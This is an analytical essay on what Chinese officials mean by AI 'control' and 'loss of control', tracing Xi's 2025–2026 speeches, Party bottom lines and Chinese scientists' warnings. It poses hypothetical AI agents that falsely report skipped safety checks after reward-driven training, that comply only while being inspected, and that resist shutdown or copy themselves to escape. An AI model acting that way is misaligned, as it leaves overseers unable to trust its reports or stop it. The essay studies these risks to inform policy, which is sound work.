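Officials use a separate phrase, 自主可控 ("independent and controllable"), for independence from foreign suppliers. Xi used it in April 2025 when he called for China to develop its own AI chips and basic software. A data centre that depends on American chips is not controllable in this sense, even if every machine works, because the US government could block further deliveries.

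CSET translates the phrase as "autonomously controllable", which an English reader could easily take to mean that an AI system controls itself. Graham Webster, DigiChina's editor, explains that the phrase clearly refers to freedom from foreign dependence or interference. Xi expressed the same idea more simply in 2018, when he said core AI technologies should be "firmly grasped in our own hands".

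The 2021 norms contain an early official statement of human control over AI. In a passage on making AI "controllable and trustworthy" (可控可信), they require people to keep full power to make decisions and allow them to suspend an AI system at any time. The norms also state that AI should "always" be under human control, and Xi used almost the same words in Shanghai in July 2026. The idea was therefore familiar to Chinese officials before he took it up.

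Officials do not always distinguish between these kinds of control. The draft rules on ethics reviews list systems that can influence public opinion alongside highly autonomous systems that make decisions affecting people's safety or health. Reviewers who are good at spotting political trouble may know little about why an autonomous system might ignore its instructions.

### Keeping human judgment

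In July 2026 the Party journal *Qiushi* published an essay with a broader idea of human control, *让技术永远成为人的工具* ("Let technology always be a human tool"). It was signed Wen Ping, a pen name used for commentaries. Sinocism, which translated the essay, dates it to 15 July, two days before Xi spoke in Shanghai. Arcesati mentions an essay that appeared the day before the speech, which seems to be the same one.

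Wen asks whether people will give up their judgment and submit to algorithms. Wen complains that some people already believe algorithms should direct business, social life and even the design of institutions, and traces this mistake to a Western habit of judging everything by its efficiency.

Wen most fears that AI will decide who receives information, resources and opportunities while the public can neither understand nor question its decisions. People would then become "data nodes". Wen argues that machines extend human abilities and should not be alienated into a force that dominates people. "Alienation" is a Marxist term that the State Council also used in 2017. The essay also quotes Confucius's remark that a gentleman is not a vessel, meaning that a person, unlike a pot, should not be limited to a single function.

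This kind of loss of control can happen even when a machine follows its instructions. Suppose a bank employee can reject any loan the software recommends, but after a few years of good results she approves them all without reading them. The software hasn't malfunctioned and she can still overrule it, but she no longer knows enough about the loans to tell when she should.

Arcesati contrasts the Party's broad view with Western debates, which focus more on threats to human survival from superintelligence. The broad view usefully covers harms that are already happening, but it also makes "human control" harder to test. In an interview published on 22 July, the academic Zhu Konglin worried about models whose output people cannot fully predict, and he wanted a red line requiring AI to always serve people and never dominate them (People's Daily, 2026). Two days later, in the same newspaper's overseas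 edition, Wang Meihua warned that students who let AI write their essays might lose the ability to think for themselves. An official asked to protect human control could respond by testing advanced models or by telling schools to set stricter homework rules.

Wen proposes some practical measures, including ethics reviews from research to use, rules that make AI decisions traceable and explainable, and ways of holding companies accountable. Wen writes that "technology for good" will remain a slogan without such institutions, which is an unusually frank warning for a Party journal. But most of the duties fall on companies and developers, and the essay does not discuss the state's own use of algorithms. Citizens have more to lose when the system they cannot question is a police system rather than a shopping app, though their position is otherwise much the same.

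### A model that lies to its operators

Suppose a Chinese company builds an AI agent to maintain the software of a power grid. It trains the agent on Chinese chips, filters its answers on forbidden political subjects and protects it well against hackers. During training, the agent learned that reporting success earned it higher scores. It now tells the engineers it has run safety checks that it skipped.

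| Kind of control | What an inspector would find | Is the agent controllable? |
|---|---|---|
| Political control | The filter blocks forbidden subjects | Yes |
| Protection against intrusion | No hacker has got in | Yes |
| Independence from foreign suppliers | The chips and software are Chinese | Yes |
| Human control of its behaviour | Engineers make decisions based on false reports | No |

The engineers can still switch the agent off whenever they like, as the 2021 norms require, so the company could argue that the agent passes the last test too. But the engineers have no reason to switch it off as long as they believe the reports. Beijing had a similar problem with its grain reserves, where it could not dismiss dishonest managers until it found out that their records were false. Human control therefore requires accurate information as well as the power to switch the agent off.

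Deception could undermine political control too. An agent that can tell when inspectors are testing it might obey the censorship filter during the test and get around it afterwards. So even an official who cares only about censorship has reason to worry about whether the agent is honest.

Now suppose the company is offered an American agent that reports its mistakes and follows the engineers' instructions, but answers questions about any political subject. It would be much safer for the grid, though it fails on political control and independence. A regulator who checks only filters and suppliers would reject it and approve the Chinese agent that lies. The formula does not prevent this, because it does not rank the kinds of control or require an AI system to satisfy all of them.

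To catch the Chinese agent, an inspector would have to test for deception directly. One way is to log the safety checks in a separate record that the agent cannot alter, and compare it with the agent's reports.

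## How "loss of control" entered Xi's statements on AI

On 21 January 2025, Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang, a member of the Politburo Standing Committee, took a question at the World Economic Forum in Davos about how AI could serve everyone. He said that if the world let countries "descend into a disorderly competition" over AI, it would turn into a "gray rhino". His answer appears in the Chinese Consulate General in Mumbai's *Ding Xuexiang on Enabling AI and Other Scientific and Technological Innovation* (2025).

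Ding used "grey rhino" to describe a race between governments, not machines that disobey people. Wucker's term fits because everyone can see such a race coming and leaders can still choose to ignore it. The race was especially visible that week because the Chinese company DeepSeek had released its R1 model the day before.

Ding also compared developing AI to driving on an expressway, where a driver who doubts his brakes won't dare to press the accelerator. On this view, safety allows AI to develop faster. That is a reasonable argument for safety, but it doesn't depend on any catastrophe, since ordinary accidents would be enough to frighten off customers and investors. Someone who thought AI development might end in catastrophe would want to slow it down as well as make it safer.

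Ding called China's own rules "robust" and said that China would not engage in "excessive international competition". He wanted the United Nations to lead in making rules for AI, as it had in nuclear safety and biosecurity. His warning was easy for a Chinese leader to give abroad because it required no Chinese company or ministry to change what it was doing.

At the Politburo's April 2025 study session, Xi called AI's risks "unprecedented" but used none of the worst-case phrases. His language was milder still that November, when he addressed Asia-Pacific leaders in South Korea and asked only that AI be "beneficial, safe and fair" (Xi, 2025, *Jointly Forging a Sustainable and Brighter Future*).

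### Two speeches in January 2026

On 20 January 2026 Xi told provincial and ministerial leaders that AI was changing how people produce, live, learn and work, but was also bringing some "latent hazards" (潜在隐患). He wanted them to use its opportunities for development and to strengthen governance to avoid its risks. AI and China's shrinking population were his two examples of how conditions were changing. Xi did not describe the hazards, and he did not mention AI when he turned to national security later in the speech.

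Xi was more specific ten days later, at the Politburo's study session on future industries. In the *Qiushi* text, he puts loss of control of technology (技术失控) first among three "new types of risk" that officials should deal with in advance.

The speech does not contain the Chinese term for artificial intelligence. Xi gives priority to six fields: quantum technology, biomanufacturing, hydrogen and fusion energy, brain-computer interfaces, sixth-generation mobile networks and "embodied intelligence", which means robots and other machines that AI controls. The technology that escapes control could be a robot or an engineered microbe. AI is still a natural reading because Yu Xiaohui, the expert who briefed the Politburo that day, came from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government institute that also works on AI.

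Xi used his most urgent language for the "chokepoint" problems that leave China dependent on foreign technology, calling for "extraordinary measures" and solutions as soon as possible. He asked officials to address the new types of risk by building systems for monitoring, early warning and emergency response.

Xi used the terms "latent hazards" and "loss of control" ten days apart, to different audiences and on different subjects. Those differences are enough to explain the change in wording, and he is unlikely to have become more alarmed in so short a time.

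### The double-edged sword

On 8 July Xi spoke to about 4,300 people in Beijing at a meeting that combined the national science awards with the assemblies of China's two main scientific academies. The last of his six points was about the ethics and security of science and technology. He said that AI and other frontier technologies were developing and spreading faster, and that their "double-edged sword" effect ("双刃剑"效应) was becoming increasingly apparent. Hubei Daily (2026) published the full speech the next day.

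Trivium China's *Xi Jinping grows wary of AI risks* (2026) concluded that his tone had moved from AI that "might go wrong" to AI that "is going wrong". A safer conclusion is that he now thought AI's drawbacks were showing along with its benefits. A hazard that is latent in January and apparent in July does sound closer, but people call almost every new technology a double-edged sword, and the metaphor implies benefits as well as harms. Xi also gave no example of anything that had gone wrong, and most of the speech urged scientists to innovate faster.

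His remedies were mostly familiar. He asked for clear ethical standards in AI and the life sciences, and for better risk assessment, monitoring, early warning and emergency response. He also wanted stronger protection for important facilities. That is relevant to AI if a system could attack them or help someone else do so, though he did not make that connection.

### The Shanghai speech in Chinese and English

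Nine days later Xi spoke at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, this time entirely about AI. The second of his four observations was about risk, and he began it by asking governments to take seriously AI's "inherent and secondary risks" (内生和衍生风险).

The Chinese words for "inherent" and "secondary" mean roughly "arising from within" and "derived". An inherent risk comes from the AI system itself, such as a model learning to hide its mistakes. A secondary risk comes from how people use the system, such as companies replacing so many workers that a town loses its main source of income. Xi gave no examples, but specialists would have recognised the terms, because technical guidelines that Chinese regulators backed in September 2025 sort AI risks in a similar way. Those guidelines also count biased training data as an inherent risk, so the term doesn't necessarily refer to a machine that resists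 its operators.

Xi then called for laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response to "筑牢安全底线" (firmly build the safety bottom line), prevent misuse and keep AI "always under human control". The official English version, "strengthen the line of security", translates 底线 (bottom line) only as "line", which obscures the phrase's link to bottom-line thinking.

A Chinese official would notice the shared word but would also know that the phrase is common. On the same page as Xi's speech of 8 July, Hubei Daily printed a Xinhua report crediting prize-winning research on materials and minerals with helping to build China's energy "safety bottom line". The report used the same verb as Xi. Officials in Zhejiang also held a safety bottom line against the typhoon. By using the phrase, Xi places AI among the many fields where the state wants to maintain a minimum standard of safety, but the phrase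 is not evidence that he considers AI an exceptional threat.

"Loss of control" (失控) comes near the end of the speech. In the official English, governments should "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control" because AI is advancing at "a staggering speed". The Chinese sentence uses a "the more, the more" structure, in which the faster AI develops, the more promptly (及时) people must improve those measures. This is a stronger demand than the English one because it ties the pace of the precautions to the pace of the technology. If the precautions fell behind, people would have to speed them up or slow AI down, though Xi did not discuss slowing it down.

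The same sentence contains a second demand, that governments judge the 尺度 of regulation, meaning its degree or extent, more precisely the faster AI develops. Chinese officials use this word to warn against going too far as well as not far enough. The official English translation obscures this because it mentions only oversight that is "precise and effective". Chinese listeners therefore heard a caution about excessive regulation immediately before the warning about loss of control.

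When he described China's own policy, Xi compared AI to a fine horse that should run both fast and steadily. This resembles Ding's argument about brakes. The passage also contains the full formula "safe, reliable and controllable", though the official English version, "safe, secure and controllable", omits "reliable".

Xi made specific promises about development. Over five years, China would offer developing countries 5,000 places in AI training programmes and help 30 countries use its AI weather-warning system. It would also build cooperation centres with six international groupings, including the African Union. He gave no such figures or deadlines for preventing loss of control. The speech could easily have included a promise to test certain systems or to report serious accidents to other governments, although a keynote to foreign leaders is not the place for a technical safety plan.

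### What the summaries left out

The January readout has only six characters, 防范相关风险 ("guard against related risks"), in place of Xi's three new types of risk and his warning system. The drafters may have shortened the passage to save space or to keep worrying language out of a text meant to encourage new industries, or editors may have added the longer wording to the speech later.

The drafters had to save space, because CSIS's copy of the readout is about half as long as the speech. They cut good news as well as bad, including Xi's claim that China's future industries ranked in the world's first tier. They also cut his list of six priority fields and his comparison of leaders who don't understand new technology to blind men feeling an elephant. Concealment would be a more convincing explanation if they had removed only the risks.

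Later editing is harder to rule out, but Xi's speech of 20 January is slight evidence against it. Editors kept the mild phrase "latent hazards" when they published the speech on 30 April, so they were not strengthening every passage about AI that spring.

The July speeches are a better test of the first two explanations because their full texts came out almost immediately. Xinhua's Chinese summary of the 8 July speech, which Hubei Daily printed on the same page as the speech itself, omits the double-edged sword metaphor. So does Xinhua's English report, *Xi calls for advancing Chinese modernization through sci-tech innovation* (2026). The official summary of the Shanghai speech, which China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published, omits the sentence on forestalling loss of control.

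These words were public in July. Drafters leave out strong language about AI even when it is available in the full text, so its absence in January is weak evidence that the leadership wanted to hide its concern. The absence also doesn't show that Xi lacked this concern in January or developed it during the spring.

The omissions suggest that "loss of control" was not yet a fixed formula that officials were expected to repeat. The drafters kept established phrases, such as "safe and controllable" in the first July summary and "always under human control" in the second, and would have been much more reluctant to cut "loss of control" if it had been equally established. Premier Li Qiang had warned of "losing control" in Dalian in June, so the words were spreading among the top leaders, but Xi did not use them on 8 July.

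### How specialists read the July speech

Arcesati, of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, considers the Shanghai speech Xi's first known mention of loss of control specific to AI, because in January he was discussing future technologies in general. She writes in DigiChina's collection of comments that the phrase probably refers to AI systems going wrong.

She doubts, however, that it shows concern about "alignment", the problem of making an AI system pursue the aims its designers intended, because neither the speech nor other signals from Beijing make this clear to her. Her best evidence in favour is the word "inherent", which could mean that Xi worries about design flaws in models and unpredictable behaviour. She is right to be cautious about a single word, especially one that also covers biased data.

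Lu, of Eurasia Group, pays more attention to where Xi put AI safety in his remarks. She writes that Chinese leaders used to leave it to the end or mention it briefly in a list, but that Xi gave it a prominent place in Shanghai. She also noticed that he had devoted more attention to it on 8 July.

Her observation is correct for Shanghai, where risk was the second of four points. But it was the fifth of five in the January speech and the sixth of six on 8 July, so Xi still left it until last when speaking to Chinese officials and scientists. The subject explains part of the difference, because a speech entirely about AI has more room for AI safety. Yet the April 2025 session was also about AI, and the risks appeared in its readout only after three paragraphs on development.

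The change of position therefore supports Lu's explanation that Beijing is addressing foreign listeners. She argues that while Chinese models lagged, officials saw the dangers of the most advanced systems as distant and thought regulating particular uses was enough. Now that the models are close to the frontier, she says, Chinese companies want customers abroad and China wants a leading role in making the rules. These listeners include the more than 200 prominent figures, among them AI researchers and former heads of state, who signed a call for the United Nations to set binding "red lines" for AI.

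The concern could be real despite this motive, since a government can want to impress foreigners and also fear its own companies' systems. Lu adds that China still places only modest requirements on the general-purpose models that other products are built on.

Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China was struck instead by the speech's continued support for open-source AI models, which anyone can download and run. Some observers had expected China to retreat from open source because training advanced models has become so expensive that companies may prefer to charge for access, and because publishing models becomes more dangerous as they grow more powerful. Schaefer thinks Beijing won't give up open source yet, because it could make much of the world depend on Chinese technology.

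She nevertheless expects stricter regulation, because Xi called for new laws, monitoring and emergency response. She predicts this will soon mean more pre-release testing of what models can do and tighter limits on what companies may publish.

Testing before release is especially important for open-source models, because a company can switch off a model on its own computers after an accident but can't recall copies that others have downloaded. In his first observation in Shanghai, Xi encouraged countries to share models openly, and in his second he asked them to keep AI always under human control. He didn't discuss what to do with a model that is too dangerous to share. Arcesati mentions media reports that China might restrict foreign access to some of its open models, but she can't tell whether officials fear that the systems are unsafe or that foreigners will acquire Chinese know-how.

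### A word without a settled definition

The specialists have to infer what Xi means partly because "loss of control" has no established definition for AI in Chinese literature, a gap noted in Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2026). Writers generally define control first and then count anything that falls short of that definition as loss of control.

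Suppose a regulator decides that a company controls an AI agent only if its engineers can shut the agent down within one minute. An agent that takes two minutes to stop because of a slow network is out of control under this definition, and so is one that has copied itself to computers abroad and that nobody can stop. The definition treats these as the same kind of failure, even though the first needs a technician and the second could be a national emergency.

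In the usual Chinese approach, "loss of control" also includes systems that nobody ever controlled, although in ordinary speech people lose only what they once had. If a company released a model whose behaviour its engineers had never learned to direct, the release would count as loss of control from the first day. A regulator would therefore not have to wait for a dramatic escape before acting.

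The meaning of "loss of control" depends on what "control" covers, and Chinese officials also use that word for censorship, cybersecurity and independence from foreign suppliers. A chatbot that answers forbidden political questions could count as loss of control, and so could an American ban on chip sales. Foreign researchers usually use the phrase more narrowly. The International AI Safety Report of 2025, written by experts from many countries, describes AI systems that operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it.

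Tsinghua CISS published its finding on 20 January 2026, ten days before Xi raised loss of control of technology with the Politburo. He did not define the term then or in July. Leaders often set a direction and leave definitions to ministries, but a warning system needs one sooner than a speech does, because someone has to decide which events should trigger a warning.

### After Shanghai

At the White House on 24 September, Xi again called for AI to always remain under human control. Two months later he hosted the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen, where he spoke about AI only as a source of growth.

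On 18 November, Xi told business leaders that large AI models had "emerged in large numbers" in the region and that countries should cooperate more on AI, which he presented as a way to turn innovation into growth (Xi 2026, *President Xi's keynote speech at APEC CEO Summit 2026*). The next day, in a speech to the leaders of the member economies, he called the digital economy and AI "engines of innovation-driven growth" and encouraged "the broad application of AI" (Xi 2026, *Building an Asia-Pacific Community and Writing a New Chapter*). He did not mention any danger from AI in that speech, though at the same summit a year earlier he had at least asked for it to be safe.

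AFP's *China's Xi calls for greater international cooperation on AI* noted that pressure was growing on the major powers to do more about AI's risks. But Xi had good reasons to talk about open markets, because APEC is mainly about trade and the United States had that week announced tighter limits on China's access to advanced AI chips. His silence in Shenzhen on AI's risks is therefore weak evidence that he had stopped worrying about them. It does show that he can discuss AI before an important audience without any of the approved language on safety, including the formula "safe, reliable and controllable".

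### Which worst-case phrases have reached AI

Xi does not directly apply "bottom-line thinking", "black swan", "grey rhino" or "extreme scenarios" to AI in his speeches of January and July 2026, his remarks at APEC that November, or the April 2025 readout. He also does not do so in Xinhua's readout of the January 2019 speech, where "black swan" and "grey rhino" appear several paragraphs away from AI. He may have done so in a speech that the Party has not published.

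Other officials have gone a little further, and Xi has come close several times.

| Phrase | Closest use to AI | What the phrase described |
|---|---|---|
| Bottom-line thinking | Ethical norms from a government-appointed committee, September 2021 | How people who manage AI should think |
| Safety bottom line | Xi in Shanghai, July 2026 | A minimum standard for AI |
| Black swan | Xi at the Central Party School, January 2019 | Major risks in general; he separately asked for laws on AI |
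| Grey rhino | Ding at Davos, January 2025 | Disorderly competition between countries over AI |
| Extreme scenarios | Central National Security Commission, May 2023 | National security in general; AI came two paragraphs later |
| Extreme-scenario thinking | Xi on natural disasters, April 2026 | Catastrophes such as floods, with AI as a tool for disaster work |

The pattern could mean that Xi does not put AI in the same class as financial crises, epidemics or war. But he may simply use different words for technology. Since 2025 he has repeatedly asked for monitoring, early warning and emergency response for AI, the same preparations he wants officials to make for floods, so he could be planning for the worst without using worst-case language.

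"Loss of control" is also more informative than any of the phrases Xi has not applied to AI. An official who hears "black swan" learns only that something terrible and unexpected might happen, while "loss of control" at least indicates what kind of failure to look for. It still falls well short of a named scenario, the first of the five marks of tail-risk reasoning, because Xi has not said which systems might escape control, how, or what damage would follow.

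## Whose catastrophe: the Party's rule or humanity's survival

An official imagining the worst that AI could do might picture the Party losing power or millions of people dying. Leng explains that people draw bottom lines according to their own interests and values, so it helps to ask what the Party's bottom lines protect.

### What the Party's lists protect

In Study Times, the Party theorist Xin Ming told officials to make policy for "the worst possibilities" and to keep five bottom lines in mind, according to the Centre for China Analysis and Strategy, an Indian research group. The first was that nobody may challenge the Party's rule. The others were that China must have no systemic financial risk, control key technologies, stay within environmental red lines and never sacrifice its core national interests.

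None of the five is about how many people might die. A disaster that killed millions would almost certainly destabilize the Party or the banks too, so the omission may matter little for the largest catastrophes. The line about key technologies matters more for AI, because it gives officials a reason to build powerful systems but no reason to hold back.

An earlier list, the "seven bottom lines", applies to online speech. *Seven Bottom Lines*, Farris's entry in the China Media Project's dictionary, traces it to 10 August 2013. That day Lu Wei, the new head of China's internet regulator, met well-known social media users at the state broadcaster's headquarters. They agreed to respect the law, the socialist system, the national interest, citizens' legal rights, social order, morality and factual accuracy.

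By mid-November the authorities had "handled" at least 100,000 accounts on Weibo, a site similar to Twitter. In August 2014 the regulator ordered Tencent, which runs the messaging service WeChat, to make its users accept the seven lines. The order did not define them, and no earlier law or regulation had mentioned them. A company that doesn't know what the lines prohibit will probably delete more than it has to, which suits a government worried about dissent.

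The Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency, has described AI's dangers mostly as things people might do with it or to it. In August 2025 it warned that false information was contaminating the data used to train AI models. It cited research in which harmful output rose by 11.2% when 0.01% of the training text was false. Its examples of possible damage included manipulated share prices, wrong medical diagnoses and public panic. The ministry's job is to catch spies and saboteurs, so the dangers it describes are weak evidence of what worries the leadership most.

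Xi has stated his priorities more clearly to the security services. In January 2017 he told them to protect the Party's hold on power above all else, according to Radio Free Asia's *China's President Calls on Law Enforcement to Protect Party Rule* (2017).

Four years later Xi gave senior officials a version that avoids ranking the Party above the people. After telling them to keep to bottom-line thinking, he called for the "organic unity" (有机统一) of political security, the people's security and the supremacy of the national interest, as quoted in Hunan Daily (2021). On this view, whatever protects the Party also protects the people. That is often true. A civil war, for example, would be terrible for both. But it was false in Wuhan in January 2020, when officials suppressed doctors' warnings to keep the city calm, leaving residents exposed to the virus.

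### Humanity at the Security Council

Chinese diplomats talk much more about humanity. On 18 July 2023 the United Nations Security Council held its first meeting on AI. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences was one of the experts who briefed it, according to China Daily (2023). Zeng said that AI carried a risk of human extinction in both the short and long term. He added that nobody had yet given a superintelligence any practical reason to protect people.

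China's ambassador, Zhang Jun, thanked Zeng and then set out the government's position. AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, holds the text as *2023 Remarks by Ambassador Zhang at the UNSC Briefing on AI* (2023). Zhang wanted to keep AI from becoming "a runaway wild horse" and called safety "the bottom line that must be upheld", three years before Xi spoke in Shanghai of a safety bottom line for AI. He asked governments to make sure machines do not kill autonomously and people can always "press the stop button at critical moments".

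Zhang's stop button is more specific than Xi's "loss of control" because it identifies an ability people must keep. Zhang also said that leading companies should avoid developing or using technologies that might have serious negative consequences. Beijing would be making a real sacrifice if it enforced that on its own companies. Zhang singled out misuse, especially by terrorists and extremists, as a significant threat to international peace, but he did not repeat Zeng's warning about extinction.

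Parts of the speech defended the Chinese government's interests. Zhang wanted each country to be free to regulate AI according to its "national conditions", and he accused "a certain developed country" of obstructing others in order to dominate technology. At the same meeting, the United States warned against using AI to censor or repress people, according to Global News' *UN Security Council holds 1st meeting on AI* (2023). Under Zhang's proposal, each government could decide whether censorship was a proper use of AI.

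At a panel discussion reported by Zhao in the South China Morning Post, Zhang cited the United States as a warning because companies, rather than governments, control many aspects of its technology. He seems to think that keeping AI under human control partly means keeping it under state control.

China was still using this language in June 2026, when Shen Jian, its disarmament ambassador, told a UN meeting that the responsible military use of AI mattered for the "common security of humanity", according to the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance (2026) at Fudan University. In the same speech he called the military use of AI an irreversible trend. These statements are good evidence of how China wants other governments to see it, but weaker evidence of what it fears, since an ambassador does not give orders to Chinese laboratories.

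### Scientists who warn of extinction

Several Chinese scientists have described a catastrophe for everyone, without mentioning the Party. The most eminent is Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University, who won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science. In October 2023 he and Xue Lan, a Tsinghua scholar of technology policy, wrote a paper on extreme risks with foreign researchers. Sheehan quotes their warning that unchecked AI could lead to the "marginalization or extinction of humanity". The group asked large technology companies to spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

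In 2025 Yao said that once large models are intelligent enough, "they will deceive people". Zeng has compared how a superintelligence might see people to how people see ants, and he signed a 2023 letter calling for a pause in the largest AI experiments. Both statements appear in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China*, a memo from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that campaigns against building superintelligence. MIRI chose quotations that make cooperation with China look possible, so the memo is a poor guide to how common these views are among Chinese researchers.

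Chinese AI scientists disagree about how pressing the danger is. Sheehan reports that at the World AI Conference in July 2024, Yao and Zhou Bowen, the director of the state-affiliated Shanghai AI Lab, called for an urgent shift of research towards safety. Gao Wen, who lectured the Politburo in 2018, said that artificial general intelligence was a distant possibility. Yet he had co-written a 2021 paper arguing that such a system would be catastrophic if it learned to improve itself and people had not taken sufficient precautions. Gao's two views are compatible, but a leader who hears that the danger is far off has less reason to take precautions now.

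Sheehan thinks scientists have better access to the leadership in China than in the United States. American company executives dominate their country's debate over AI policy, while Chinese executives are less eager and less able to shape the debate in China. Academics hold most of the seats on the Chinese government's advisory bodies, and officials consult them when drafting rules. Xue chaired the committee that wrote the 2021 ethical norms. Xue, Yao and Zeng are among the leaders of the China AI Safety and Development Association, founded in February 2025, which presents itself abroad as China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes.

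Their influence is clearest in the norms' requirement that AI always be under human control. Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative, a short statement of principles for other countries, echoed this requirement in October 2023. After the Third Plenum in July 2024, an article in the People's Daily also called for research into making general-purpose large models safe and controllable. Sheehan considers this concern similar to that of Western safety researchers.

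The leaders may have adopted the phrase without sharing the scientists' reasons for it. A Party that wants to control the press, the army and the internet would find "always under human control" appealing even if it knew nothing about superintelligence. The leaders also receive mixed advice, since researchers in Beijing reportedly told Premier Li Qiang that China was far behind the United States. Yao's prestige makes it likely that some leaders know about his warnings, but outsiders can't tell whether they believed him.

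### The Fudan report on superintelligence

On 17 July 2026, Fudan University released a report on artificial superintelligence (ASI) at the Shanghai conference where Xi spoke that day. The report's title, as given in the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's announcement (2026), is *Risk Transformation and Ethical Responses in the Age of ASI*. Twelve researchers wrote it, led by Yang Qingfeng, who works on the ethics of technology.

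In the Chinese text, Yang and his colleagues write that superintelligence raises the question of whether humanity can keep overall control (总体控制). They doubt that confinement would work. In the Fudan report, they warn that people who put a superintelligence in a cage would soon find the cage open or discover that the cage itself had become the superintelligence.

The researchers would rather have people and machines agree on contracts. An "Ethicist AI" would detect conflicts between values and refer the hardest ones to a human committee, which would have the final say. When the parties revised a contract, a person's vote would count as much as a superintelligence's. The researchers argue that unequal votes would turn the contract into a command, which people would be too weak to enforce against a superintelligence. But people that weak could not enforce a contract either, as the researchers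 partly admit when they say that a superintelligence might reinterpret every line.

The report's approach to AI ethics is also ultimately meant to help make China a leading technological power, so the researchers sort ethical issues by their effect on innovation. One of their tests is whether an issue would damage or reorganise the "basic order" (基础秩序), a term they do not define. They list fairness and social divides among the issues that could cause a social crisis. They group "value alignment" (making AI share human values) with privacy, as a problem that engineers can handle and that would not cause such a crisis.

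This is strange in a report about humanity losing control, because a badly aligned superintelligence is the usual explanation of how that would happen. The researchers may have had today's chatbots in mind when they made the table. Even so, someone who judges dangers by their effect on social order can easily rank inequality above a machine that nobody can stop, because inequality is already causing trouble.

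### Would fear for the regime be enough?

China's leaders might guard humanity against an AI catastrophe even if they cared only about staying in power. A defender of this view could argue that an uncontrolled AI would threaten the Party's rule, that the leaders believe this, and that they would make sacrifices to prevent it.

The premise that an AI disaster would threaten the Party's rule is strongest for the worst disasters. An AI system that killed everyone would kill the Party's members too, and one that took over the army or the power grid would compete with the Party for control of the country. The premise is weaker for harms that leave the Party in place. If Chinese AI caused a disaster mainly in other countries, the Party could survive it. And an AI that obeyed the Party perfectly could help it stay in power indefinitely, whatever citizens wanted. Many people would call that a catastrophe,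 but concern for regime security would give leaders no reason to prevent it.

There is moderate evidence that China's leaders believe in the danger. Xi has warned of loss of control in speeches to Chinese officials and to foreigners, and he has access to scientists who fear extinction. But he has never said publicly that an AI might overthrow the Party, and he may expect good supervision to be enough, as it would be for a chemical plant. Triolo's view that Beijing regards falling behind in AI as an existential threat is also plausible, and leaders who hold both beliefs have to weigh one risk against the other.

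The Party spends freely on its own security. In 2017, China spent more on domestic security than on its armed forces. The Party would surely fund laboratories that test whether AI models obey instructions. Slowing AI development is a different kind of sacrifice, because it could weaken the Party against the United States.

Suppose the leaders think that racing ahead brings a 5% chance that AI escapes control and destroys the Party, and a 4% chance that American dominance destroys it. Slowing down would cut the risk from AI to 1% but raise the risk from American dominance to 10%. If we ignore the small chance of both happening, the Party's total risk is 9% if it races and 11% if it slows down. Leaders who cared only about the Party would race, even though this made loss of control five times as likely, while someone who cared only about human survival would slow down.

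If the United States agrees to slow down as well, the danger from American dominance stays at 4%. The Party's total risk from slowing down then falls to 5%, and the same selfish leaders would choose caution. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why regime security could make Beijing sincere about an international agreement and still unwilling to act alone. For the agreement to work, China would also have to believe that the Americans were keeping to it.

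### How protecting the Party can raise the danger

Regime security can also lead to policies that make an AI catastrophe more likely. Censorship takes attention away from other dangers, since an engineer who spends the week before a launch checking a model's answers about Xi has less time to test whether it can hack into a power station. China's first rules on algorithms and deepfakes required "safety/security evaluations", but Sheehan explains that their purpose was to stop content that was politically sensitive or infringed on citizens' economic and social rights.

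On the other hand, censorship has given the state experience in inspecting AI products and ordering companies to change them. A government without it would have to start from nothing to block a dangerous model. Inspectors could use the same powers to test for hacking or deception, if their superiors asked them to and they had the skills.

Secrecy is harder to defend, because it makes other laboratories more likely to repeat a mistake. If a Chinese laboratory lost control of a model for a few hours, officials might keep it quiet to protect the Party's reputation and avoid helping foreign rivals. Foreign companies have commercial reasons to hide accidents too, but journalists and legislators in their countries have a better chance of finding out.

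The Party's fear of falling behind may do the most harm. Xin's list made control of key technologies a bottom line, so a ministry that delayed a powerful model to protect one bottom line could appear to breach another. Xin warned against looking for the quickest solution, which he compared to drinking poison to quench thirst. He was writing about risks in general, but the comparison fits a government that releases a Chinese system before testing it properly because it fears American AI.

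### A chatbot, a pathogen and an off switch

How much the two concerns overlap depends on what the AI does. A popular chatbot might give accurate answers about the Party's past mistakes and explain how people in other countries have organised protests. The officials who wrote the seven bottom lines would see this as an emergency, but it would not threaten human survival. It might even help protect people, because a chatbot that answers freely could also tell them about an accident that officials wanted to hide.

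Both concerns are reasons to want companies to have reliable control over what their models say. A company that keeps failing to stop its chatbot from discussing a subject will probably also struggle to stop it from explaining how to make a weapon. Even for someone who dislikes censorship, the failure is a useful warning about the company's control over its models.

Concerns about the Party's rule and humanity's survival mostly overlap in the case of a pathogen. If a model helped an extremist group make a virus deadlier than COVID-19, it would kill people everywhere and could set off the kind of unrest China saw in November 2022. Zhang's warning about terrorists covers this case. The precautions are also fairly easy for the Party to accept. Companies can leave dangerous biology out of the training data, test whether a model gives useful help with it, and block such requests with filters like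 those they already use for politics. None of this would set China back much in its competition with the United States.

Open models complicate this, because anyone who downloads one can remove its filters, and Xi wants countries to share models. The agreement could also break down after an outbreak began. People everywhere would need to know immediately what had escaped and which model had helped to make it. Local officials would have the same reasons to delay reporting it as they had in Wuhan, and stronger ones if a Chinese company had built the model.

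The third case is a system that evades shutdown, perhaps by copying itself to another computer when engineers try to turn it off. Neither the Party nor anyone else wants a system that nobody can stop. According to MIRI, in September 2026 China's cybersecurity and AI standards committee, TC260, discussed industry reports of models resisting shutdown and breaking out of containment.

Leaders would want to avoid this outcome whether they feared for the Party's rule or for humanity's survival, but how much they would give up to avoid it may depend on which concern came first. If engineers saw early signs of this behaviour in China's best model, leaders who put human safety first would favour stopping work on it and warning other countries, while those who put regime security first might favour fixing it in secret and carrying on, in case the Americans did not stop.

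Protecting the Party's rule and protecting humanity could also lead to different answers about who should be able to shut AI systems down. China's army would want its AI systems to keep running when an enemy tried to disable them, for example by moving to a spare data centre during an attack. But a system that is good at this would be harder for its own operators to stop if it began to treat them as the enemy.

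## What China has done about worst-case AI risks

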